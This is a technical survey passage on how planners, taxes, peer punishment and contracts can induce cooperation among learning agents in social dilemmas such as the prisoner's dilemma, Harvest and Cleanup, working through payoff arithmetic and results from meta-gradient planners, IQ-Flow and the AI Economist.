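# Centralised and decentralised mechanisms for social dilemmas among learning agents

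## Social dilemmas among learning agents and what makes a mechanism centralised

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do or at least in the short run, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. Overfishing is a standard example, because an extra boat earns money for its owner while everyone who fishes there shares the loss of fish. Economists and biologists have studied social dilemmas among people and animals for decades. Computer scientists study them among learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward, and find that these agents usually learn to defect.

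Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of remedy. A central body can pay, fine or tax the agents, or the agents can pay, punish and judge one another. Many proposals combine the two, which makes the labels "centralised" and "decentralised" misleading for them, since a mechanism can be central in one respect and not in another. It helps to begin with the smallest possible dilemma, where one can calculate exactly how much a remedy has to change the payoffs.

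### Why independent learners defect

Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this prisoner's dilemma to test current language models, which defect when no mechanism is present. It describes cooperating as giving up 1 to give the other agent 2.

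*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the general conditions for a two-player social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must yield more for each player than mutual defection (2 against 1 in the prisoner's dilemma used here), being exploited (2 against 0), or taking turns exploiting each other (2 against an average of 1.5). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed, fear or, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both. Greed is the motive if exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it (3 against 2). Fear is the motive if defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with it (1 against 0).

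Now put two independent learners into the game. An independent learner adjusts its behaviour from its own rewards alone and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. Say that it cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. Its expected payoff is

2pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 2q.

An agent that learns by gradient ascent moves p in whichever direction raises this payoff. The gradient, meaning the slope of the payoff in p, is

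q(2 − 3) + (1 − q)(0 − 1) = −1,

and it is −1 for every q. No partner is so cooperative that the slope turns positive. With a step size of 0.01, an agent that starts out cooperating half the time stops altogether after fifty steps. Yet welfare, the sum of both payoffs, is 2 + p + q, so it rises by 1 for each unit of p. The gap of 2 between the two slopes is the benefit to the partner, and that benefit never enters the agent's own reward.

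Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, treat every game of two players and two actions this way. A player's slope depends on the other player's strategy unless u is zero, where u is the sum of the player's two payoffs when the actions match, minus the sum when they differ. Here u is (2 + 1) − (3 + 0) = 0, so the slope is constant. They prove that play then converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Their players know the payoffs and each other's current probabilities of choosing each action. Players who see only the moves can follow a noisy estimate of the same slope.

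So a remedy has to raise the payoff of cooperating relative to defecting by more than 1. Mechanisms differ mostly in where that increase comes from.

The argument, however, covers only agents that choose a single probability and remember nothing. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study agents that remember one round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and never stop experimenting. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With one round of memory, always defecting is one possible equilibrium. Another is "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates after a round in which both agents did the same thing and defects otherwise. The learners keep drifting between strategies because a run of odd experiences can reverse the order of two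 estimates. A reversal is less likely when the gap between the estimates is wide, so the learners should cooperate more of the time when the gap is wider for win-stay, lose-shift than for constant defection. This rule of thumb predicted the simulation results well, scoring 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

Agents without memory can still come to cooperate if their learning is coarse enough. In the simulations of *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), when either the exploration rate or the learning rate was reduced, cooperation emerged only if the gain from defecting was small. This cooperation seems to reflect luck in the learning process more than an incentive anyone could rely on. The incentive can be real when agents' current actions change the future state of the environment, but the outcome still depends on their starting policies. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and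 promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) describes a case in which, under weak exploration, only about half of the possible starting policies lead to cooperation, and the rest leave the agents stuck near defection. Because independent learners usually defect but do not always do so, a fair test of any mechanism needs a baseline run without it.

### From two agents to many

The public goods game extends the dilemma to n agents. Each agent may contribute 1 to a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor r between 1 and n and shared equally among all the agents, whether or not they contributed. Each contribution returns r/n, which is less than 1, to the agent that made it. The slope of an agent's payoff in its own probability of contributing is therefore r/n − 1, which is negative whatever the others do. The group as a whole gains r − 1 from each contribution.

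Tewolde and colleagues use three players and r = 1.5. Each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and keeps 1 if nobody does. A player that contributes nothing while the other two contribute gets 2. The prisoner's dilemma used as the running example is also a public goods game. Its payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 result when two agents each start with 1, each contribute either 3 units or nothing, and r is 4/3.

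Larger groups make cooperation harder in two ways. With r fixed at 1.5, a contributor recovers half of its unit in a group of three but only 0.015 of it in a group of a hundred. In a pair, an agent can respond to a defector by defecting, but in a large group doing so also harms everyone who contributed.

### Harvest and Cleanup

In both games so far, cooperating is a single choice. Leibo and colleagues object that real cooperation is a property of a policy, a rule for turning observations into actions, and that agents must learn to carry it out. They call a social dilemma played out over many steps in a simulated world a sequential social dilemma. To check whether a world qualifies, they take policies that count as cooperating or defecting, estimate the long-run payoffs when agents using them interact, and apply the conditions above. Two of their worlds, Gathering and Wolfpack, reduce to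 a prisoner's dilemma under this procedure. Yet they found a factor that makes cooperation more likely to emerge in one and less likely in the other, so there is good reason to look beyond the payoff table.

Much of the later work uses two other worlds. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, Harvest. Agents walk around a grid and earn 1 for each apple they pick. An empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.1 per step if more than four apples remain nearby, 0.05 if three or four remain, 0.01 if one or two remain, and never if none do. Each agent earns the most in the short term by picking fast, but a group that picks fast leaves the patches bare for the rest of the episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps.

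In Cleanup, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, apples grow in a field, but more slowly as waste builds up in the river that feeds it. Each episode starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow. Some agent has to leave the field to clean the river, which earns no direct reward, while the others stay and eat. Because Cleanup requires work whereas Harvest requires restraint, a remedy for one may not suit the other.

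Independent learners do badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents first on their own rewards and then on a common reward, in which every agent receives the group's total. In Cleanup, the return was 0 with own rewards and 970 with the common reward. In an open version of Harvest, the returns were 67 and 420, respectively.

They also drew Schelling diagrams, which plot the payoffs of cooperating and defecting against the number of other cooperators. Harvest showed fear, because an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, but one defector was enough to do severe damage, since it would pick the last apple in a patch. Cleanup showed greed, because once enough others were cleaning (at least three), an agent did better by staying with the apples. These diagrams compare two particular sets of trained policies, so they don't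 rule out other ways of cooperating or defecting.

In the Harvest experiments of Perolat and colleagues, agents at first moved at random and the apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes they had become good at picking, and the group's harvest fell to less than half of what random play had yielded. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, mainly because the agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam, not because they showed restraint. The shooting kept more agents out of play at any time, which gave the apples time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents' policies were much less sustainable.

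The same researchers introduced four measures because a single total would not have shown most of this. In these measures, Rⁱ is agent i's total reward over an episode, N is the number of agents and T is the number of steps.

- Efficiency is the group's reward per step, ΣRⁱ / T, averaged over episodes.
- Equality is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rⁱ − Rʲ| / (2N ΣRⁱ), which is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. It equals 1 when all agents earn the same.
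- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a group that strips the field early scores far lower.
- Peace is the average number of agents not in a time-out at any step. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, divide it by N to get a share.

None of the four measures is sufficient on its own. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, mutual defection gets the maximum equality score of 1 but a welfare of only 2, while one agent exploiting the other gets an equality score of 0.5 and a welfare of 3.

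Efficiency must be measured carefully when agents can punish each other. In the original Harvest, the beam does not directly change rewards, so it lowers them only by reducing the number of apples picked. Hughes and colleagues replaced it with a fine that subtracts 1 from the punisher's reward and 50 from the target's. In their Harvest runs, groups that policed themselves ate far more apples than their net reward suggested, because fines took away so much of that reward. Whether punishment looks successful can therefore depend on whether a study counts apples or net reward. In Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues counted the waste cleaned, which directly measures who contributes to the common good.

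### Four questions in place of one label

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes decentralised institutions as those with no single trusted authority that makes and enforces decisions for the group. This is a sensible start, but one party can make a decision and another can enforce it. It seems clearer to ask four questions about any mechanism: who sets the rule, who applies it, who must observe what, and who pays.

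| Mechanism | Who sets the rule | Who must observe what | Who applies it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The planner, for everyone | The planner: every agent's actions or results | The planner | An outside budget, or the agents through fines and taxes |
| Peer punishment | Each agent, for itself | The punisher: what the target did | The punisher | The punisher and the target |
| Public reputation record | Each agent decides how to treat a bad record | The record-keeper: past conduct; partners: the record | Later partners | Agents with bad records, in lost cooperation; whoever keeps the record |
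| Enforced contract | The agents that accept it | The enforcer: what each party did | The enforcer | The parties, to one another |

A planner, a central body that changes the agents' rewards to raise welfare, is the most centralised of these mechanisms, and peer punishment is the least. Even so, in the fining version of Harvest, the designers fixed how much reward a fine takes away, at 1 from the agent that imposes it and 50 from the agent that receives it, and the agents decide only whom to fine.

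By the usual convention, a mechanism is centralised if one body, outside the group or above it, sets the incentives or rules for all, and decentralised if the agents themselves set and apply the incentives from what each can observe. Reputation and contracts are harder to classify. With a public record, the agents make every judgement themselves, but somebody has to collect the information and keep it accurate, unless it spreads by gossip, which Tewolde and colleagues mention as an alternative to a public review system. A contract with an outside enforcer meets neither definition in full, because the agents write their own terms but depend on the enforcer to see what they did and change their payoffs.

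The question of who pays is separate from the others. If a planner pays 1.5 for each act of cooperation in the running game, more than the 1 required, both agents learn to cooperate, and the planner then spends 3 every round while the scheme lasts. A contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5 also reverses the incentive. Cooperating now earns 2, compared with 1.5 for defecting, if the partner cooperates, and 1.5, compared with 1 for defecting, if the partner defects. Once both cooperate, neither has to pay the other, though enforcement may still cost something. The contract does, however, require both agents' consent and an enforcer they both trust.

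The answers also distinguish between ways a mechanism can fail. A planner with sound aims cannot reward behaviour it cannot observe, while a neighbouring agent may observe the behaviour but have no reason to use its own resources to punish it.

Newer designs go further in mixing centralised and decentralised parts. Caftory and colleagues train one reward model from comparisons of whole episodes, ranked on a social measure such as equality or peace. The goal and the reward model are centralised, but each agent learns from the predicted rewards while acting only on what it can see around it. So far they have tested the method only in Harvest, and they present it as a proof of concept.

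### Centralised training is something else

"Centralised" can also describe training in which one trainer uses every agent's data to train them all. Each agent may then act separately on its own observations. Guo and colleagues include two such methods. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) uses a value estimate that draws on all the agents' observations. VDN (value decomposition networks) learns a value for the whole team as the sum of one value per agent. Both are ways of building agents rather than institutions that the agents live under.

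In the running game, a trainer with both agents' data could estimate the slope of −1 more accurately, but if each agent still maximises its own payoff, better estimates only lead it to defection more reliably. If each agent instead maximises the sum of the payoffs, the slope becomes +1, and two independent learners will learn to cooperate without a common trainer. VDN both pools the data and maximises the team's total, so its results don't show which of the two helped. Pooling data does not always help. MAPPO did well in Cleanup but fell behind independent learners with a common reward in one of the Harvest variants, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning from everyone's observations together.

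The two meanings of "centralised" are easy to confuse. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* uses "centralized" for both centralised training and reward sharing, and reports that populations with shared rewards did better in a mixed-motive world than populations driven by intrinsic motivation. This result is evidence about shared rewards and does not support using a central trainer.

The distinction matters in practice because centralised training assumes that one developer has access to all the agents. Hughes and colleagues also point out that a group's total reward may be unavailable for training, for example for privacy reasons, and that agents trained on it can overfit to their training partners. Mechanisms like those in the table require less, since a planner can tax agents it did not help train, and agents from rival firms can accept a contract without revealing to each other how they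 learn.

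## A planner that adds rewards and penalties

A planner that already knows the payoffs in the running prisoner's dilemma example can easily make cooperation the better choice for each agent. An agent gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, so the planner only has to reward cooperation by more than 1, fine defection by more than 1, or combine a smaller reward and fine that add up to more than 1.

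Choosing rewards and penalties is harder when the planner doesn't know the payoffs, or when no single action counts as cooperating. For these cases, researchers have built planners that learn which incentives to give while the agents learn how to respond.

### What a bonus and a fine cost

At the threshold of 1, the planner gives out two bonuses totalling 2 a round. Mutual cooperation raises the agents' combined payoff before bonuses from 2 to 4, so the bonuses equal the whole gain. They are a transfer rather than a loss, since the agents receive them. But a planner that counts them as a loss ends up no better off than if it had let the agents defect.

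A fine of 1 for defecting lowers the agents' payoffs only until both cooperate. If each agent cooperates with probability p, their expected payoffs before fines add up to 2 + 2p, and the fines subtract 2(1 − p), which leaves 4p. Until the agents cooperate half of the time, this is less than the 2 they would get in total from mutual defection without a planner.

When the incentive is exactly 1, the slope is zero and the agents learn nothing, so the planner has to set it above 1. The table shows two agents that start at p = 0.5 and learn with a step size of 0.01, playing one round per step.

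| Size of bonus or fine | Steps until both always cooperate | Bonuses paid by then | Bonuses per round afterwards | Fines taken by then | Fines per round afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 224 | 3 | 76 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 149 | 4 | 51 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 111 | 6 | 39 | 0 |

A heavier fine takes less in total only if the agents eventually stop defecting entirely, because they stop sooner under the heavier fine. If each agent keeps defecting in 5% of rounds because it is still experimenting, a fine of 3 takes an average of 0.3 per round from the pair, and a fine of 1.5 takes 0.15.

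If an agent cooperates with probability p, a bonus of size b for cooperating averages bp a round, and a fine of the same size for defecting averages b(1 − p). A planner that wants to keep the total of bonuses and fines low should therefore start with bonuses and switch to fines once agents cooperate more than half the time.

### Following welfare through the agents' next step

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built a planner that discovers this switch by itself. It observes what the agents do and adds a reward or a penalty to each agent's payoff. Its goal is welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs before these rewards and penalties.

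Ordinary reinforcement learning suits this planner badly because a bonus does not change welfare in the current round. It only changes what the agents do after they have learned from it. The planner therefore works out how its rewards and penalties will alter the agents' next learning step, and follows the gradient of welfare through that step. A gradient taken through another agent's learning is called a meta-gradient.

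Let θᵢ stand for the parameters of agent i's policy, Vᵢ for its expected payoff from the game, Bᵢ for the payment it can expect from the planner (negative for a fine) and ηᵢ for its step size. The agent climbs the slope of its total payoff:

Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Bᵢ)

The planner then predicts welfare V after every agent has taken this step. For small steps,

V(θ + Δθ) ≈ V(θ) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV(θ).

Of everything on the right, only the payments Bᵢ depend on the planner's own parameters φ. Differentiating with respect to φ gives the planner's update, with κ as its step size:

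Δφ = κ Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇_φ∇ᵢBᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

The factor ∇ᵢV is the direction in which agent i would have to change to raise welfare. The factor ∇_φ∇ᵢBᵢ measures how a change in the incentives would redirect the agent's learning. When the two point in the same direction, the planner strengthens the incentive.

In the running game, suppose the planner controls only a bonus b for cooperating, and each agent adjusts its probability of cooperating directly. If the first agent cooperates with probability p, its expected payment is bp. The slope of this payment in p is b, which rises by 1 for each unit of b. Welfare also rises by 1 for each unit of p. The second agent contributes the same amount, so with equal step sizes the update is Δb = 2κη. The bonus therefore grows by the same amount at every step, whatever its current size, and the basic rule does not make it stop just above 1.

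A cap on payments or a cost term can stop it. Baumann and colleagues set the cap at 3. With the cost term, the planner maximises predicted welfare minus α‖B‖, where ‖B‖ is the length of the vector of expected payments and α is 0.0002 in most of their experiments. Each of their agents adjusts a parameter θ and cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Once an agent almost always cooperates, extra incentive therefore barely changes its behaviour, and the cost term can outweigh the small gain in welfare.

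### Three matrix games, and the planner switched off

Baumann and colleagues tested the planner in three games that pay each agent 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In Chicken the only motive to defect is greed, and in Stag Hunt it is fear. The third game is a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs differ from those in the running example, but cooperating still lowers an agent's own payoff by exactly 1, so the same threshold applies. The agents initially cooperated a quarter of the time and played 4,000 episodes. Each result is an average over ten runs.

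| Game | Payoff of a lone defector | Payoff of a lone cooperator | Mutual cooperation without a planner | With the planner | 4,000 episodes after switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The planner first rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation had become common, it stopped these rewards and penalised defection instead, and the amount it handed out per round then shrank towards zero. Across the prisoner's dilemma runs, it handed out an average of 0.77 per round.

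Whether cooperation lasted without the planner depended on the game. In Stag Hunt, an agent does better by cooperating once its partner cooperates more than half of the time, so the planner only has to get both agents past that point. Mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium and continues without the planner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the slope returns immediately to −1 and cooperation collapses. Results for Chicken varied widely between runs, but this had little effect on total reward, since one cooperator and one defector together earn 5.5, compared with 6 for two cooperators. A temporary planner can therefore move agents from a bad equilibrium to a good one only if the game already has a good one.

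These figures come from a planner that could calculate the value of every policy exactly. When it had to estimate values from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, and the planner gave out more than four times as much reward in both games. Cooperation stayed high in Stag Hunt, at 96.0%. A budget-balanced planner, which could only move reward between the agents, reached 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma but only 69.2% in Stag Hunt. With exact values, the method also worked in a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

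### Beyond matrix games

There is little evidence on whether the method works in worlds where cooperating takes many steps, and most of it is discouraging. In *FoRL Spring 2023 Project Report*, a student course project at ETH Zürich that was not peer reviewed, Ji, Qin and Lei (2023) rebuilt the planner and tested it in Wolfpack and Gathering. In the prisoner's dilemma, they got up to 100% cooperation even with estimated values, which they attributed to averaging over 1,024 samples at a time instead of one. In Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more if both are near when one catches the prey, the planner did not change the share of joint captures. They found no benefit in Gathering either.

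Ji and colleagues capped the planner's payments at 0.05 per step in both worlds, while an apple in Gathering is worth 1, so the planner may have been too weak to outweigh the motive to defect. They also had no earlier experience of training such agents. Their finding about cost seems more solid. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner pushed its payments to the cap despite a penalty on spending, and paid nothing if the penalty was too high. They trace this to an objective that is linear in the payments, and the constant update of 2κη in the running game shows the same linearity. This finding does not fit the falling payments that Baumann and colleagues reported, so the cost term may work only for some settings of the method.

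Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, also found Baumann and colleagues' method numerically unstable beyond matrix games. Their own incentive designer still uses a gradient through the agents' learning step, but differs in measuring the incentives' effect from new play. After the agents learn from the current incentives, they play again, and the designer calculates how the welfare in this new play depends on those incentives through the learning step.

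The planner was tested in Escape Room, a small game in which an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but only if a set number of others pull a lever, which loses each of them 1. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best possible total is about 26, which is 30 from three escapes, minus 2 for the lever pulls and about 2 for two bonuses of just over 1. The planner reached this optimum, and it also reached the optimum of about 40 with ten agents and five needed at the lever. In a version with two agents, it learned to give the one at the lever slightly more than 1 and the one at the door nothing.

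A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed in seven of eight runs of Escape Room, and the successful run used the same random seed that was used to tune its settings. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the planner's reward, which in any episode contains no information about the incentives the planner chose in that episode. Also, if a bonus stays below 1, nobody pulls the lever, so the planner gets no signal that it is getting closer.

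### IQ-Flow: changing the game instead of predicting the learner

Both meta-gradient planners use the agents' policy parameters and gradients. A developer might supply these for its own agents, but rival firms have good reason to keep them private. Both papers suggest that a planner could instead fit a model to each agent's observed actions, but neither tests this.

Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2023), in *IQ-Flow*, removed the need to look inside the agents. Their planner does not ask how an agent will learn. It asks which action would be best for the agent under the current incentives, and whether that is also the best action for the group. It works as follows:

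1. The planner stores a record of play, with every agent's observations, actions and rewards.
2. From this record it estimates the long-run value of each action in three ways: for the group's total reward, for the agent's own reward with incentives, and for the agent's own reward without them. It uses a method for learning from recorded data that estimates how well a nearly optimal policy would do, even if no agent has followed that policy.
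3. For each recorded situation it compares the agent's best action under the incentives with the group's best action, holding the other agents' actions fixed. If they differ, it changes the incentives so that the group's best action becomes more valuable to the agent.
4. If they agree, it makes no such change. Extra cost terms discourage large incentives, including where the agent would have chosen the right action anyway.

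The method still uses a meta-gradient, which passes through the planner's own value estimates instead of the agents' learning. In a matrix game, the planner's task is complete when cooperating gives an agent a higher reward than defecting, whichever action its partner takes. In the running game, this again requires the incentives to exceed 1.

IQ-Flow needs no knowledge of the agents' parameters or learning rules, but it needs every agent's observations, actions and original rewards, which is a demanding requirement when the agents have different owners. Guresti and colleagues call the method fully decentralised. Each agent does learn on its own, but a single body sets the incentives for all of them.

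Guresti and colleagues compared IQ-Flow with Yang and colleagues' incentive designer, reporting scores before deducting bonuses. In the five-agent Escape Room, both methods reached the optimum of 28, and IQ-Flow reached it faster. In the ten-agent version, IQ-Flow reached 45, while the older designer did no better than agents without incentives. But Guresti and colleagues say they could not reproduce the older designer's published success in the ten-agent version, so its result may reflect their implementation more than the method.

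A two-agent version of Cleanup gives a more informative comparison. In good runs, agents under IQ-Flow did as well as agents trained on a shared reward, while those under the older designer did slightly worse. The older designer also rewarded the agent that was eating apples, which needed no encouragement, whereas IQ-Flow rewarded only the cleaner. The designs still differed slightly, because Yang and colleagues had given their designer a direct signal of which agents had cleaned, and Guresti and colleagues replaced this signal with the agents' full set of actions.

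IQ-Flow became unstable late in training, when the agents' policies drifted away from what the planner had learned. Guresti and colleagues dealt with this by making the agents relearn from scratch every 1,000 episodes, which is hardly possible with agents in use. They had more success when they froze a trained planner and let new agents learn under it. Those agents learned faster than agents with a shared reward and ended up with a higher return.

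### Rewards learned from ranked episodes

All these planners start from rewards that the environment supplies at each step. But one can often judge a whole episode more easily than a single action. Multi-Agent Reward Prediction, the shared reward model of Caftory and colleagues, builds on such judgements. It assigns a reward to each observation and action so that the better of two ranked episodes has the higher total. If the predicted rewards of episodes x and y add up to s(x) and s(y), the model's probability that x is better is

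e^s(x) / (e^s(x) + e^s(y)).

Training fits these probabilities to the rankings and gives more weight to pairs that differ widely on the social measure used to rank them. The predicted rewards replace the agents' original ones, which is a more drastic intervention than adding a bonus, and only someone who controls what the agents learn from can make it.

In the running game, ranking outcomes by welfare puts mutual cooperation (4) first, a lone defection (3) second and mutual defection (2) last. If the model rewards each agent based only on its own action, this ranking requires a higher reward for cooperating than for defecting, which removes the dilemma. Ranking by equality puts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection above a lone defection. The first preference requires a higher reward for cooperating and the second requires a higher reward for defecting, so no reward based only on an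 agent's own action can satisfy both. The model therefore needs some information about the other agent's action.

In Harvest, the model does see the area around an agent. When agents were trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm) and rewarded for the apples they ate, they stripped the field and never recovered. With rewards learned from rankings by efficiency, they reached a stable, cooperative harvest. When Caftory and colleagues trained the model on whole episodes, it came to predict less reward for eating an apple with no others around it than for eating one with four neighbours, which encourages the restraint that Harvest requires. When they trained it on the path of one agent at a time, they found no significant difference between the two cases, although the agents' behaviour improved about as much. So good group results don't guarantee that the model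 has learned what produces them.

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used rankings to prepare agents for shocks. They recorded 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random around a tree with 16 apples, and removed some of the apples halfway through. They gave each episode a resilience score by comparing four indicators with their values in an undisturbed run: apples eaten, apples left, inequality and the time between meals. The score is the harmonic mean of the four comparisons, so one bad indicator lowers it sharply. They then learned a reward from the episodes, ranked by score, and added it to each agent's own reward for eating.

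They then tested the trained agents on three kinds of shock: lost apples, slower regrowth and an agent that temporarily moved at random. The agents ate the last apple in only 13.2% of episodes, and they ate more apples and sustained the supply for longer than every baseline. They were also more resilient than agents trained with PPO on apples alone, but not significantly more than agents trained with QMIX, a method that learns values for the whole team. In a larger world with four agents, the agents ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for PPO, though the gain in resilience was again not significant. The evidence that the learned incentives prevented collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved resilience.

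### What the planner must know

Welfare has to be defined before a planner can raise it. The sum of payoffs is a natural choice in a matrix game, where one agent's point is by definition worth as much as another's. In more complex environments, planners tend to improve what the measure rewards and neglect the rest. When Caftory and colleagues ranked episodes by efficiency alone, equality steadily declined in one version of their method. Multiplying efficiency by equality corrected this, but only after somebody had noticed the problem. Several of the rewards that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues learned scored well on resilience because the agents hardly ate. In a tax experiment by Yang and colleagues, the planner's score, productivity times equality, peaked early because high taxes had evened out incomes. Production then collapsed before recovering. Rankings make a goal easier to state, but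 somebody still has to choose it. The rankings in both studies that used them came from exact formulas, and nobody has yet shown that these methods work with people's inconsistent judgements.

Planners have also been given a lot of information. Yang and colleagues' designer saw the entire map of Cleanup, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues' method requires the full state and the time at which a shock begins. Not knowing the agents' payoffs may be easier to overcome than not seeing the full state. In the running game, a planner that did not know the threshold could raise the bonus slowly until the agents changed their behaviour. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) treats a more general version, in which the planner learns the agents' unknown costs from their responses while it steers them. It assumes that each agent's best response does not depend on what the others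 do. This is true of the prisoner's dilemma, where the slope is −1 for every partner, but not of Stag Hunt, and it would be a poor assumption for Harvest. The method also does not help a planner that cannot tell who cleaned the river.

The agents keep changing as the planner learns. By the time the planner has worked out how they respond, they may respond differently, partly because of its own incentives. Baumann and colleagues' planner looks only one learning step ahead and assumes that the agents follow a simple gradient. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) lets the planner revise its incentives once per season, from noisy observations, and assumes that the agents play an equilibrium of the new game in every season. Under that assumption, the planner never has to track agents that are still adapting. A planner that changes its incentives slowly enough could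 come close to meeting the assumption, but the agents would spend longer under bad incentives.

The frozen version of IQ-Flow suggests a simpler approach, which is to keep the incentive fixed. In the running game, a constant fine of 1.5 works on any independent learner that reliably performs gradient ascent on its own payoff, without the planner having to predict anything. Adapting the incentive is useful while the planner is searching for the right one or after the environment changes. At other times it can do harm, because agents can exploit it.

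Suppose that a planner pays an agent a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating while it cooperates less than half of the time, then switches to a fine of 1.5 for defecting once it reaches half. An agent that settles at cooperating 49% of the time earns about 1.25 more per round than one that always cooperates, if its partner behaves the same way in both cases. The learners in Baumann and colleagues' experiments could not have learned to do this because they respond only to the current slope of their reward, but an agent that can foresee the planner's next move might.

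## A planner that taxes and redistributes

A planner can also make cooperation worthwhile without adding any reward from outside, by taxing part of each agent's income and sharing the proceeds equally. The agents' combined payoff stays the same. Agents could agree among themselves to share income this way, but with a tax, a central body sets the rate for everyone.

### The rate at which cooperating pays

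Suppose the planner in the running game takes a fraction t of each payoff and gives half of the revenue to each agent. An agent then ends up with 1 − t/2 of its own payoff and t/2 of its partner's. Cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so it changes the agent's income after tax by

−(1 − t/2) + 2·(t/2) = 3t/2 − 1.

An agent earns more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does, if the tax rate t is above 2/3. At a rate of 0.8, for example, a lone defector ends up with 1.8 and a lone cooperator with 1.2. An agent that cooperates then earns 2 instead of 1.8 if its partner cooperates, and 1.2 instead of 1 if its partner defects.

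The tax has the same effect on an agent's choice as a bonus of 3t/2 for cooperating, so even a rate of 100% is only as strong as a bonus of 1.5. But the tax needs no outside budget, and the planner only has to observe payoffs, not who cooperated. In Cleanup, a tax on apples would give the cleaners an income even if the planner couldn't see the river, though agents that did nothing would get the same share.

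In the public goods game, the tax has to cover everything an agent ends up with, including what it keeps out of the pot. A contributed unit pays r/n to every agent, so taxing this income and sharing it equally changes nothing. A unit that an agent keeps is worth 1 to it before tax and 1 − t + t/n afterwards. Contributing pays if

r/n > 1 − t + t/n, which means t > (n − r)/(n − 1).

| Agents (n) | Multiplier (r) | What a contributed unit returns to its contributor | Tax rate above which contributing pays |
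|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.505 |

With r fixed, a contributor in a larger group gets back less of its unit, so the tax must take nearly all of a kept unit to make contributing the better choice. A large group can manage with a lower tax if contributions are productive enough. In the last row, a contribution returns half a unit to each of a hundred agents, so a rate just above one half is enough.

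Agents are slow to learn to contribute even under very high tax rates. At 100%, the slope of an agent's income with respect to its probability of contributing is only (r − 1)/n, which is 0.005 for a hundred agents and r = 1.5. With a step size of 0.01, agents that start by contributing half the time would need 10,000 steps before they always contributed.

The other drawback is that the tax applies equally to units withheld from the pot and units earned by useful work. At the threshold, an agent keeps r/n of anything it earns privately, or a quarter in the group of six, so it will give up any work that takes effort worth more than a quarter of what the work yields. The matrix games contain no such work, so a high tax does no harm there.

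### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) studied a planner that must consider how its taxes affect agents' work. In their main world, Gather-Trade-Build, four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each year and divides the revenue equally among the agents at the end of the year. It observes incomes, possessions and market prices, but not skill.

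An agent with C coins that has done a total amount of labour L has the utility

(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where η is above 0 and makes each further coin worth less than the one before. The agents learned to specialise. Those with little building skill gathered and sold materials, and the skilled ones bought materials and built.

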